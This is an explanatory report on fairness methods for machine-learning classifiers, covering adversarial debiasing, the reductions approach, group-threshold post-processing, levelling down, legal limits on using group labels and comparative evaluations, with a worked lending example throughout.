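SearchFair uses the stand-in for the fairness gap only to produce candidate classifiers. It trains a classifier with some penalty weight, measures the real gap in its decisions, and adjusts the weight. Once it has one weight that leaves the gap in group A's favour and a larger one that reverses it, it repeatedly halves the interval between them. Under fairly mild technical conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in that interval makes it zero. SearchFair reached gaps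 very close to zero on all six datasets tested, and only one other method matched it. On the Adult dataset, however, the methods that achieved demographic parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

### Adversarial debiasing

Training can also use a second model to build in fairness. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor to estimate the label and an adversary to estimate the group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can estimate the group no better than it could without that output, the output carries no information about the group.

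Without any information about a lender's applicant, the best estimate is a 60% chance of belonging to group A, which gives an average log loss of 0.673. An adversary that sees the lender's decisions can estimate 71% for approved applicants and 48% for refused ones, which lowers its loss to 0.645. The reduction of 0.028 equals the mutual information between decision and group, which the prejudice remover penalises. Kamishima and colleagues compute it with a formula, while Zhang and colleagues train a model to detect it, which lets them handle sensitive attributes with many values, such as age in years.

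At each step the adversary's weights move to reduce its own loss, L_A. The predictor's weights, W, move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where both gradients are taken with respect to W. Following the first term reduces the prediction loss, L_P. The middle term removes the part of that movement that lies along the adversary's gradient, so the predictor can't improve by making the group easier to guess. The last term actively raises the adversary's loss, with strength α. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. It can then learn the link between label and group for itself, and gains from the prediction only if that adds something beyond the label.

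In an artificial test, the data contained group membership and a second feature correlated with it. Ordinary training gave group membership a positive weight. Adversarial training gave it a negative weight, which cancelled the information about the group that the second feature carried. The predictor therefore used group membership to satisfy demographic parity.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor satisfies demographic parity if the best possible adversary predicts group membership no better with the predictor's output than without it. The proof doesn't hold for a weak adversary, which may fail only because it can't detect the pattern. If the adversary can fit only linear relationships, the proof covers only linear dependence. In the example with distances of 1 and 2.33, a linear adversary detects no difference because the average distance is the same in both groups. A stronger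 adversary would detect that everyone at 2.33 belongs to group B. A linear adversary can therefore miss the same kind of dependence as the covariance constraint.

The Adult experiment aimed for equalized odds between the sexes, using an adversary designed to respond to both the score and the yes-or-no decision. Accuracy on test records fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates were not statistically significant. The true positive rate for women rose only from 55.1% to 55.4%, so high-earning women gained almost nothing, while the rate for men fell from 63.3% to 56.5%. Women's false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5%. Error rates therefore became more equal mostly because the classifier made more mistakes about high-earning men and low-earning women. The demographic parity gap, calculated from the published counts, fell from 17 points to about 10.

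The proofs also assume that training converges, under conditions that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge neural networks usually don't meet. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first attempts ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to increase α gradually during training. The guarantee on the training sample therefore depends on a strong adversary and successful convergence. The lender can't easily confirm either, but it can measure the gap in the final decisions.

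*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) classifies penalties and constraints as explicit methods because they put a fairness measure directly into the objective. It classifies adversarial learning as implicit because this method typically removes bias from the model's internal representation of the data.

### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) measures the gap using real selection rates rather than a smooth approximation. It turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems, each with different weights on the training examples. The method works with any training software that accepts such weights.

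Demographic parity requires each group's selection rate to be within a tolerance ε of the overall rate. This gives the lender four constraints, an upper and a lower limit for each of the two groups. The original classifier selects 50.4% of all applicants. Group A's rate is 0.096 above the overall rate, and group B's is 0.144 below it.

The method attaches a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 to each constraint and combines everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

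L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ_k λ_k × (v_k − ε)

Here Q is the classifier, err(Q) is its share of wrong decisions, and v_k is its deviation in the direction that constraint k limits. If a deviation exceeds the tolerance, a positive multiplier turns the excess into a penalty.

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. A learner chooses Q to make the expression small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers to make it large. Any constraint the learner breaks gives the opponent a way to raise the cost, so the learner does best with a classifier that is accurate and keeps to the limits. In the equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its choice, Q is the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraints. (This is exact if the multipliers can grow without limit. The algorithm caps their total at some number C, which adds a small error.)

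The software approaches the equilibrium by playing repeated rounds. It keeps a running total s_k for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets

λ_k = C × exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

The learner then finds the best classifier for these multipliers. In the exponentiated-gradient update that follows, the software adds a step size times (v_k − ε) to each running total, and the next round begins. Because the totals go through an exponential, the multiplier for a constraint that the learner keeps breaking soon takes up most of the available C. The software stops when neither side could gain more than a preset amount ν by departing from its average play so far.

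### One round for the lender

Let the lender's data contain two features, whether the applicant has a steady job and which group they belong to. In the first round every running total is zero, the multipliers cancel out, and the learner does ordinary training. It approves everyone with a steady job, which gives the familiar rates of 0.60 and 0.36. With ε = 0.01, a step size of 1 and C = 2, the update then produces multipliers that together put a price of about 0.1 on the gap between A's rate and B's. (The theory calls for much smaller steps.)

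The learner must now find the classifier that minimises its error plus 0.1 times the gap. Approving one more person in group A raises A's selection rate by 1/600, while approving one more in group B narrows the gap by raising B's rate by 1/400. On a scale where each wrong decision adds 1 to the total being minimised, approving an A applicant adds 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 and approving a B applicant subtracts 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, on top of any error. These amounts depend only on the person's group. This is now cost-sensitive classification, which means training with a different cost for each decision about each person.

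Software that only accepts weights can do this too, with each record weighted by the difference between its cost if approved and its cost if refused.

| Group and label | Cost if approved | Cost if refused | Weight | Weight under reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.167 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| A, would default | 1.167 | 0 | 1.167 | 1.2 |
| B, would repay | −0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
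| B, would default | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The weights are close to those from reweighing, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their framework can reproduce reweighing exactly, though as a case of equalized odds. Reweighing sets its weights once, from the labels, while the reductions method keeps adjusting them based on the classifier's decisions until the gap closes. If the penalty on the gap rose above 0.4, approving a defaulter in group B would score better in training than refusing one, and the software would treat those records as repayers, much as massaging does.

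Suppose the lender has a calibrated score s, the applicant's true chance of repaying given both features. Approving an A applicant has an expected loss of (1 − s) + 0.167 and refusing one has an expected loss of s, so approval has the lower loss when s is above 1.167/2 = 0.583. For group B the cutoff is 0.75/2 = 0.375. Without the constraint, both cutoffs would be 0.5. The constraint therefore acts like a separate threshold for each group, which post-processing sets directly. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves more generally that the best response to a penalty on the gap is always a set of group thresholds, which move from the lender's unconstrained choice towards full parity as the penalty grows.

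If the data lack the group column, the learner can only average the two adjustments, weighted by the applicant's probability of being in each group. The cutoff is about 0.563 for an applicant whose features suggest a 90% chance of being in group A, and 0.5 for one whose features don't help predict the group.

### Why the result is a randomised classifier

This lender's calibrated scores for applicants with and without steady jobs are 0.80 and 0.30 in group A, and 0.67 and 0.25 in group B. With a penalty of 0.1 on the gap in selection rates, every score stays on the same side of its group's cutoff, so the learner returns the same classifier and the penalty keeps rising. When the penalty passes 0.2, group B's cutoff drops below 0.25 and the learner approves everyone in group B. The selection rates become 0.60 for group A and 1.00 for group B, so the gap reverses and the penalty starts to fall.

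Neither classifier is fair alone, but a mixture can be, so the method outputs a random mixture of the classifiers from all its rounds. For each applicant, the software draws one classifier at random, with probability equal to its share of the rounds, and applies it. If no gap in selection rates is allowed, the right mixture here uses the original classifier 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%. Group B's selection rate is then 0.625 × 0.36 + 0.375 × 1.00 = 0.60, the same as group A's. The error rate rises from 25.6% to 30.4%. Without randomisation, the only rules that equalise selection rates are to approve everyone or refuse everyone, and the better of these is wrong 48% of the time.

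The lottery is hard to defend to an individual. Two people in group B without steady jobs can get different answers although their records are identical, and the one rejected might succeed by applying again. The lender also has to draw again for each applicant, because using either classifier alone for a whole day would leave a large gap that day.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search for anyone who needs a deterministic classifier. The software tries a range of fixed fairness penalties, trains one classifier for each, and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With two groups and demographic parity, only one number varies. With four groups, the search covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too much computation. In the lender's case, a grid search would find only the two lopsided classifiers, or extreme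 ones at higher penalties.

The method finds the most accurate fair classifier that the given features allow, which may not be a good one. If the lender deletes the group column and keeps only the job feature, every rule that equalises the selection rates must approve people with and without steady jobs equally often, and the most accurate such rule approves everyone.

### What the tolerance guarantees

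On the training sample, the final mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above the lowest that any mixture could achieve within the constraints, and each constraint holds to within ε + (1 + 2ν)/C. Unlike the guarantees of the other three methods, this one covers the actual rates at which the classifier approves people, and the lender can choose ν, ε and C. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the violation in the population, with an added error term that shrinks as the number of records in each group grows.

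With C = 2 and ν = 0.01, the bound's extra term is 0.51, so the bound guarantees practically nothing, even though C = 2 allows large enough multipliers for the lender's problem. Raising C to 100 reduces the term to about 0.01, but the algorithm may then need up to about 2.6 billion rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. The software checks its progress and can stop earlier. In experiments on four datasets with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, the mixtures closely followed the best available trade-offs on the training data.

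The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for the weights in every round. Logistic regression, which Agarwal and colleagues used in some of their tests, only approximates that classifier because it minimises a smooth loss instead of the weighted count of mistakes. The smooth loss replaces only the measure of accuracy, not the measure of fairness. The multipliers still respond to the real selection rates, and the lender can check the final gap on its own records.

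The method can enforce any criterion that compares average decisions among people defined in advance by group, label or features, such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It cannot enforce predictive parity or calibration, because the set of people those criteria compare changes with the classifier. The original version also handles only yes-or-no decisions and usually enforces one criterion at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two possible answers.

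## How do post-processing methods adjust a finished classifier?

Post-processing changes only the decisions of a finished classifier, so a lender can use it without the training code or the applicants' features. The lender does need data on past applicants that includes each person's group, classifier output and true label.

### Equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions

Hardt and colleagues begin with a lender that sees only the classifier's yes-or-no answers. For each group, the lender chooses two probabilities: p₁, the chance of approving someone the classifier approved, and p₀, the chance of approving someone it refused. The group's new rates are

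TPR′ = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

FPR′ = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical, refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0) and approving everyone gives (1, 1). For group A, following the classifier gives (0.3, 0.8) and reversing its decisions gives (0.7, 0.2). These four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and by varying p₁ and p₀ the lender can reach every point inside it and none outside. Group B's quadrilateral shares the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), but its other two are (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.4).

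Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both quadrilaterals. The best points in this overlap are on its upper-left edge, where the true positive rate (TPR) is as high as possible for a given false positive rate (FPR). Group A's quadrilateral limits the first part of this edge, along TPR = 8/3 × FPR, and group B's limits the rest, along TPR = 0.5 + 0.5 × FPR. The two lines cross at FPR = 3/13 and TPR = 8/13.

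To find the best common point, the lender minimises its expected number of errors, 520 × (1 − TPR′) + 480 × FPR′, over the four probabilities. This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, so some corner of the overlap is always a best solution. Refusing everyone makes 520 errors, approving everyone makes 480, and the crossing point makes about 311. (A lender that loses more from a default than from a missed customer can weight the errors accordingly.)

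| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | Refuse 3 in 13 of those approved | Approve 1 in 26 of those refused |
| True positive rate | 0.80 to 0.615 | 0.60 to 0.615 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 to 0.231 | 0.20 to 0.231 |
| Repayers approved | 288 to 222 | 96 to 98 |
| Errors | 144 to 194 | 112 to 117 |

Total errors rise from 256 to 311 per 1,000 applicants. The selection rates become 0.46 and 0.38, so the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.83 and passes the 80 percent rule, although the method was not designed to meet it. Predictive parity gets worse, because the share of approved applicants who repay stays at 80% in group A but falls from 67% to 64% in group B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that the conflict between fairness criteria depends on people's behaviour staying fixed, and that a decision maker can remove it by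 adjusting the stakes of the classification.

The calculation uses only outputs, groups and labels, so it can't show why the error rates differ. Hardt and colleagues compare two scores. One adds a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps only because it reveals the group. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. The two cases can have identical statistics, and post-processing then corrects both in the same way.

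### Group thresholds on a risk score

Random changes are wasteful, because the lender is as likely to refuse its strongest approved applicant in group A as its weakest. A risk score lets it start with the doubtful cases. Suppose the lender's decisions come from a calibrated score with a threshold of 0.5, and the applicants fall into these bands:

| Group | Score | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
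| A | 0.90 | 216 | 24 |
| A | 0.60 | 72 | 48 |
| A | 0.30 | 72 | 168 |
| B | 0.67 | 96 | 48 |
| B | 0.40 | 32 | 48 |
| B | 0.18 | 32 | 144 |

For equal opportunity, the lender can keep group A's threshold at 0.5 and lower group B's to 0.40. This approves 32 more repayers and 48 more defaulters, which raises group B's true positive rate to 0.80, the same as group A's. Errors rise from 256 to 272. If the lender instead randomly changed yes-or-no decisions, it would make at least 310 errors to achieve equal opportunity.

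Equalized odds is harder to satisfy. Plotting a group's true and false positive rates at every threshold gives its ROC curve, and the lender can reach any point on or below the curve (down to the diagonal of random guessing) by choosing randomly between thresholds. The best point the lender can reach for both groups has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.40, with 296 errors. For group B, a threshold of 0.40 reaches this point. The lender could do better for group A, so it has to make its decisions about that group worse by approving everyone who scores 0.90, four in five of those who score 0.60 and one in five of those who score 0.30.

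Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They considered a lender that profits from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds lowers profit this much because it prevents the lender from using the score's better accuracy for white applicants.

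Some newer methods are designed for demographic parity and adjust the whole score distribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one that maps each group's scores to a common distribution, much as the disparate impact remover does with a feature.

### When adjusting a score is nearly optimal

Suppose the lender had a perfect score R*, each applicant's true chance of repaying given all their features and their group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the lender could build the best possible equalized-odds rule from R* and the group alone, because once both are known, the other features add no information about whether the applicant will repay.

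A real score R only approximates R*. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

loss of the adjusted score ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d(R, R*)

Among people in the same group with the same label, R and R* may put different shares above a given threshold. The largest such difference over all groups, labels and thresholds is d. If d is 0.02, the adjusted score makes at most about 57 more errors per 1,000 than the best fair rule. Fitting the thresholds to a sample adds further error. The best fair rule may itself be poor, so Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

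The theorem is of little use for a classifier whose output is far from R*. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which post-processing fails completely. One such case, put in lending terms, has two groups of equal size, where 95% of people in group A would repay and 95% in group B would default. Whether someone has a steady job correctly predicts whether they would repay for 90% of people in each group.

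The most accurate classifier approves all of group A and refuses all of group B, with an error rate of 5%. It ignores jobs because an applicant in group A without a steady job still has a 68% chance of repaying. Its decisions therefore reveal only an applicant's group, so post-processing cannot use them to identify who within a group would repay. To equalise the error rates, it must approve both groups at the same rate, which makes it wrong half the time. Approving everyone with a steady job would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10%.

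A full score would avoid this failure because it would separate applicants with a 68% chance of repaying from those in group A with steady jobs, who have a 99% chance. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score can also fail when the model is too simple. If the software may use only one feature, it selects group membership, and after correction everyone gets the same score, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A score based only on job status would have had an error of 0.09.

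They conclude that training sometimes has to take fairness into account. They propose training a classifier with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then post-processing it with the other half. Both counterexamples rely on a group label that predicts the outcome better than any other feature, which may be uncommon in practice. In one large experiment, post-processing performed as well as competing methods.

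### Reject-option classification

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed reject-option classification in 2012. It changes only the decisions that the classifier is least sure about. The lender chooses a value θ between 0.5 and 1, and an applicant with score s is in the uncertain band if

max(s, 1 − s) ≤ θ

The lender approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the advantaged group inside the band, and keeps the original decisions outside it. This is equivalent to using a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group and a higher one for the advantaged group, both equally far from 0.5.

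With θ = 0.6, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The lender refuses 120 people in group A and approves 80 in group B, which changes the selection rates from 0.60 and 0.36 to 0.40 and 0.56. The gap has reversed, so the band was too wide. The version in AIF360 also moves the centre of the band. By default it tries 100 thresholds and 50 band widths to find a combination that keeps the chosen gap within 5 points in either direction. A band from 0.3 to 0.4 would work for this lender. It approves the same 80 people in group B and changes nothing for group A, giving selection rates of 0.60 and 0.56.

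The method leaves every confident decision unchanged and doesn't use randomness, so people with the same score and group always get the same answer. But the search may find no suitable band, and shifting both groups' cutoffs by equal amounts is generally not the most accurate choice. In the reductions example, for instance, the best cutoff for group B moved further from 0.5 than the one for group A. *Where to Intervene?* found reject-option classification the most consistent of three post-processing methods on synthetic data generated to protect privacy.

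### Calibrated equalized odds

Sometimes people use the score itself, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk estimate. If the same score meant a different risk for Black and white defendants, the judge would have a reason to consider race when interpreting it. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) therefore looks for a way to make error rates more equal across groups while keeping the score calibrated within each group.

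They measure errors with the scores instead of the final decisions. The generalised false negative rate is one minus the average score of people with a positive label, and the generalised false positive rate is the average score of people with a negative label. In a group with base rate p, calibration ties the two together:

false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate

By Kleinberg and colleagues' result, two imperfect calibrated scores can't match on both rates when base rates differ, so the method equalises one rate, or one weighted sum of the two. It takes the group with the lower rate and replaces the scores of a randomly chosen share α with the group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated, because a random sample of group A would repay 60% of the time. The share is

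α = (higher rate − lower rate) / (rate if everyone in the better-served group got the base rate − lower rate)

The lender's false negative rates, measured this way, are 0.28 in group A and 0.48 in group B. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.60 would raise its rate only to 0.40, still below group B's, so no α works. If group B's rate were 0.36, α would be 0.08/0.12, or two-thirds, and most of group A would lose their individual scores.

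A lender that then applied a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of those people, because 0.60 is above it. Group A's true positive rate would rise from 0.80 to 0.93, although the method is meant to make the score worse for that group. The method equalises average scores, which may not equalise decisions, and *BiMi Sheets* lists it as having no fairness guarantee.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On Adult, it equalised the false negative rates of men and women but widened the difference in false positive rates. On heart-disease records from 906 adults, it needed to make few changes because the two age groups already had similar weighted sums of false positive and false negative rates. On COMPAS, it had no solution. They also prove that if nobody can improve the original scores, no other calibrated method can equalise the chosen rate with fewer errors. They advise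 choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

### Using the group label at decision time

All these methods require each new applicant's group as an input. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes this as a serious practical limitation of both equalized-odds post-processing and its calibrated version. Many lenders don't record race, and those that do may not be allowed to use it.

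The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics, and a lower cutoff for one race does this openly. A lender might once have defended group thresholds as a way to avoid liability for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that effectively ends disparate impact claims under the Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using some protected characteristics to define special credit programmes, which had given them a way to serve disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading of the law.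 Cutoffs that depend on race or sex now look legally risky for American lenders, and much of the legal reason for using them is gone.

The European Union has made it easier to use sensitive data for correcting bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This suits a method that uses the group only during training. It seems a poor fit for group thresholds, which need every new applicant's group for as long as the lender uses them. Even where the Act permits processing the data, equality law may not allow different cutoffs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports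 that the Act's main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay.

When group membership isn't recorded, a post-processing method can estimate it, as the reductions learner does. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that adjusting thresholds with these estimates gives the most accurate fair rule. Estimation may not solve the legal problem of using race, however, since a lender that estimates race to set a cutoff is still letting race affect its decisions.

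### Levelling down

After the equalized-odds correction, 66 fewer repayers in group A get loans, and only two or three more in group B do. If the lender has only yes-or-no decisions to work with, the equal-opportunity solution with the fewest errors randomly refuses a quarter of group A's approved applicants and leaves group B's decisions unchanged. Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.60. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off purely to close the gap, without helping anyone else.

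It happens because most fairness measures require two rates to be equal but don't specify how high they should be. The software chooses the rates that maximise accuracy. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy least, so it typically approves some borderline cases in one group and refuses some in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of method, including the reductions method on Adult and reweighing on the German credit data. In the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues, equalized odds made it slightly harder in every group for people who would repay to get loans. These changes don't show in a report that gives only the gap between groups, so a lender should publish each group's rates.

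Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, for instance to remove an entrenched advantage. Colleges that have spent far more on men's sport than on women's may be unable to afford the men's level for everyone. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly separates avoidable levelling down from the kind that limited resources make necessary. If the lender has money for only 504 loans, each additional loan to group B means one fewer for group A. The US Supreme Court accepted a much less defensible case in 1971, when it upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them.

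The proposed remedy is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 0.80, group A stays as it is and group B's threshold falls to 0.40. If the lender has the score, this is also the most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity. If it has only yes-or-no decisions, it would have to approve half of group B's refused applicants at random, which would produce 320 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 310 under levelling down. Levelling down would therefore make 10 fewer errors but refuse 72 more repayers in group A.

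On the Adult dataset, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's, with some loss of accuracy. They reported results on the training data because test data would have added noise, so the experiment doesn't establish how the method would affect new people. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets users set minimum selection rates or forbid levelling down.

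Levelling up also has drawbacks. Of the 80 people in group B who gain a loan at the lower threshold, 48 would default, which can harm the borrower as well as the lender. The argument for a minimum rate is stronger in cancer screening, the main example Mittelstadt and colleagues use, because a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan.

### Deciding by lottery

Equalized odds usually requires some randomness, which is as hard to defend to an individual as the lottery in the reductions method. The lender, for example, refuses one in five of group A's applicants who score 0.60 and approves one in five of those who score 0.30. Pleiss and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method, since few people would accept an important decision that depended on a coin toss.

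Equal opportunity needs no randomisation if the score is fine-grained enough, because one fixed threshold per group is then sufficient. For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds per group and randomise decisions only for people who score between them, choosing the pair with the fewest people in that range. A lender could also fix each applicant's draw in advance so that nobody gains by reapplying, but this wouldn't make the draw fairer to those who lose it.

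The lender has to randomise in group A only because its score separates repayers from defaulters less well in group B. If it found features that predicted repayment better in group B, that group's ROC curve would rise, and the lender could randomise less and so make fewer deliberately bad decisions about group A. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage of equalized odds, because poor predictions about a minority reduce the lender's profit and so give it a reason to improve them.

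## Which methods do best in comparative tests?

In theory, post-processing a good risk score comes close to the best possible equalized-odds rule, but Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. Only tests on real data can show how common such failures are, and many published tests compare methods under unequal conditions.

### What a fair comparison needs

A sound comparison holds every method to the same tolerance for unfairness. Suppose the lender compares its post-processed classifier, which makes 296 errors per 1,000 applicants under strict equalized odds, with a rival trained under a fairness penalty. The rival makes 270 errors, but its true and false positive rates still differ by up to 0.1 between the groups. If the lender accepts the same difference, it can keep group A's threshold at 0.5 and approve everyone in group B who scores 0.67 and half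 of those who score 0.40. That rule makes 264 errors, so the rival looked better only because it was held to a looser fairness requirement.

A valid comparison also requires the methods to start from equally good models. If the rival uses boosted decision trees and the lender uses logistic regression, the rival may make fewer errors simply because its scores are better, regardless of its fairness penalty.

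Finally, the results have to come from held-out data, because a flexible model can look fairer and more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Most methods also have settings to tune, which researchers should choose on a separate validation sample. Otherwise, the test results favour whichever method was tried with the most settings.

### How researchers have usually tested their methods

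Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications, collected up to July 2022. Of these, 324 ran experiments, using 2.7 datasets on average. Adult appeared in 77% of them, COMPAS in 51% and the German credit data in 30%. Three used the folktables census data, which had been available only since 2021. Seven in ten tested their method with a single kind of model.

The publications used 109 different fairness metrics, and 45% used only one. The demographic parity gap was the most common, with 136 publications, followed by equal opportunity with 91. Equalized odds appeared in 51. So two papers that each report a best method may have measured different things.

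The baselines were often weak. Of the 308 publications that compared their method with another, 254 used the original model without a fairness method as a baseline. Only four included a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer and so has no gap between groups. On the Adult dataset, such a classifier is nearly as accurate as the prejudice remover with a heavy penalty.

Many papers did not compare their method with any other fairness method, including 44% of those on pre-processing, 36% of those on in-processing and 31% of those on post-processing. Of 184 publications that tested an in-processing method, only 51 compared it with a post-processing one. Only 36 publications used a validation sample. Hort and colleagues could find code for 56% of all the publications surveyed.

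Some of these habits persist. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) compares its method with other pre-processing methods on Adult and two census tasks, so it doesn't show whether setting a separate decision threshold for each group would have done better. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces FairPrep, a testing framework built on AIF360, because pre-processing methods still lacked standard evaluation tools.

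### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether newer methods improve on post-processing. They argued that earlier comparisons had used different tolerances and different base models for different methods. Post-processing software usually enforces exact equality, because that is simple to compute, while most rival methods don't achieve it. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any tolerance r, where r is the most that either the true or the false positive rate may differ between any two groups. The lender's original classifier satisfies this for r = 0.2, and the 264-error rule does for r = 0.1. A looser tolerance can also reduce the need for lotteries, and in one of their examples r = 0.05 removed it.

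To deal with mismatched base models, they introduced a procedure called unprocessing, which removes the effect of a fairness method on a classifier's decisions. The full comparison works as follows:

1. Train many models, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. Unprocess each model: take its risk scores and find the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
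3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Using only that model's scores, find the best group thresholds for each tolerance, from zero up to the model's own level of unfairness, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare these classifiers with all the original models on test data.

Steps 2 to 4 use the validation sample. For the lender, the equal-opportunity classifier lowered group B's threshold to 0.40 and made 272 errors. Unprocessing moves the threshold back to 0.5 and recovers the classifier with 256 errors. Another unconstrained classifier with 265 errors would look more accurate than the equal-opportunity classifier, but its scores are worse at separating repayers from defaulters at the best thresholds.

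Cruz and Hardt tested boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, running each learner alone and with the fairness methods compatible with it. These methods were learned fair representations, a correlation remover that transforms the features, both versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM, which trains boosted trees under fairness constraints. This gave 20 combinations, including the four learners on their own. They trained each combination with 50 random choices of settings, for a total of 1,000 models per task.

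There were 11 tasks on six datasets, which made 11,000 models in total. Five were the folktables census tasks with four racial groups, and five more were the same tasks with only Black and white people. These ten tasks used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The last task, which had its own split, used a medical survey of 49,075 records to predict who would use medical services at least ten times a year.

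On every task, applying group thresholds to the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Pre-processing did worst. Learned fair representations could make error rates nearly equal, but only with a large loss of accuracy. Among the other methods, FairGBM and the exponentiated-gradient version of the reductions method did best. The exponentiated-gradient method took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while solving for the group thresholds usually took a few seconds.

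On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced a more accurate model than ordinary training did. The most accurate model came from the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and from grid search for moving house. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods had produced fairer classifiers by finding more accurate scores, perhaps partly because some of them use much more computing power. A lender might therefore include a few fairness methods among its candidate models, keep the scores from the most accurate one, and replace its decision rule with a separate threshold for each group.

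The result fits the theorem by Hardt and colleagues, since boosted trees' scores on large tables of census data are probably close to people's true probabilities. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) likewise takes the experiments as a sign that scores from standard training software are good enough for post-processing, despite the constructed counterexamples.

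But some of the 11 tasks are more informative than others. With two racial groups, the best unconstrained models for moving house and employment already had error rates within 0.01 of each other across the groups, so there was almost nothing to correct. The medical survey had wide confidence intervals, and its scores may have been further from the true probabilities because it had fewer records.

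The study also covers only tabular data, equalized odds, and fairness methods with usable public code. A lender that isn't allowed to use race in its decisions can't adopt the winning method.

### Group thresholds against an in-processing method

In-processing, which optimises accuracy and fairness together during training, doesn't guarantee a better rule than optimising accuracy first and setting thresholds afterwards. It still has a better reputation than these results suggest. Ferrara (2026) says it typically gives the best trade-off because it optimises both together.

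Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, support Cruz and Hardt with a more general theorem. It covers all possible decision rules, however they are built, and a single fairness score calculated from group averages, such as the demographic parity gap. They prove that every rule with the best possible trade-off between fairness and performance applies a fixed threshold to each group's probabilities of a positive label. In-processing can at best produce the same rule. For some criteria, including predictive parity, the best rule may approve people below a threshold instead of above it, so the lender might have to prefer the applicants in group A who are less likely to repay. The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, which compares two rates at once.

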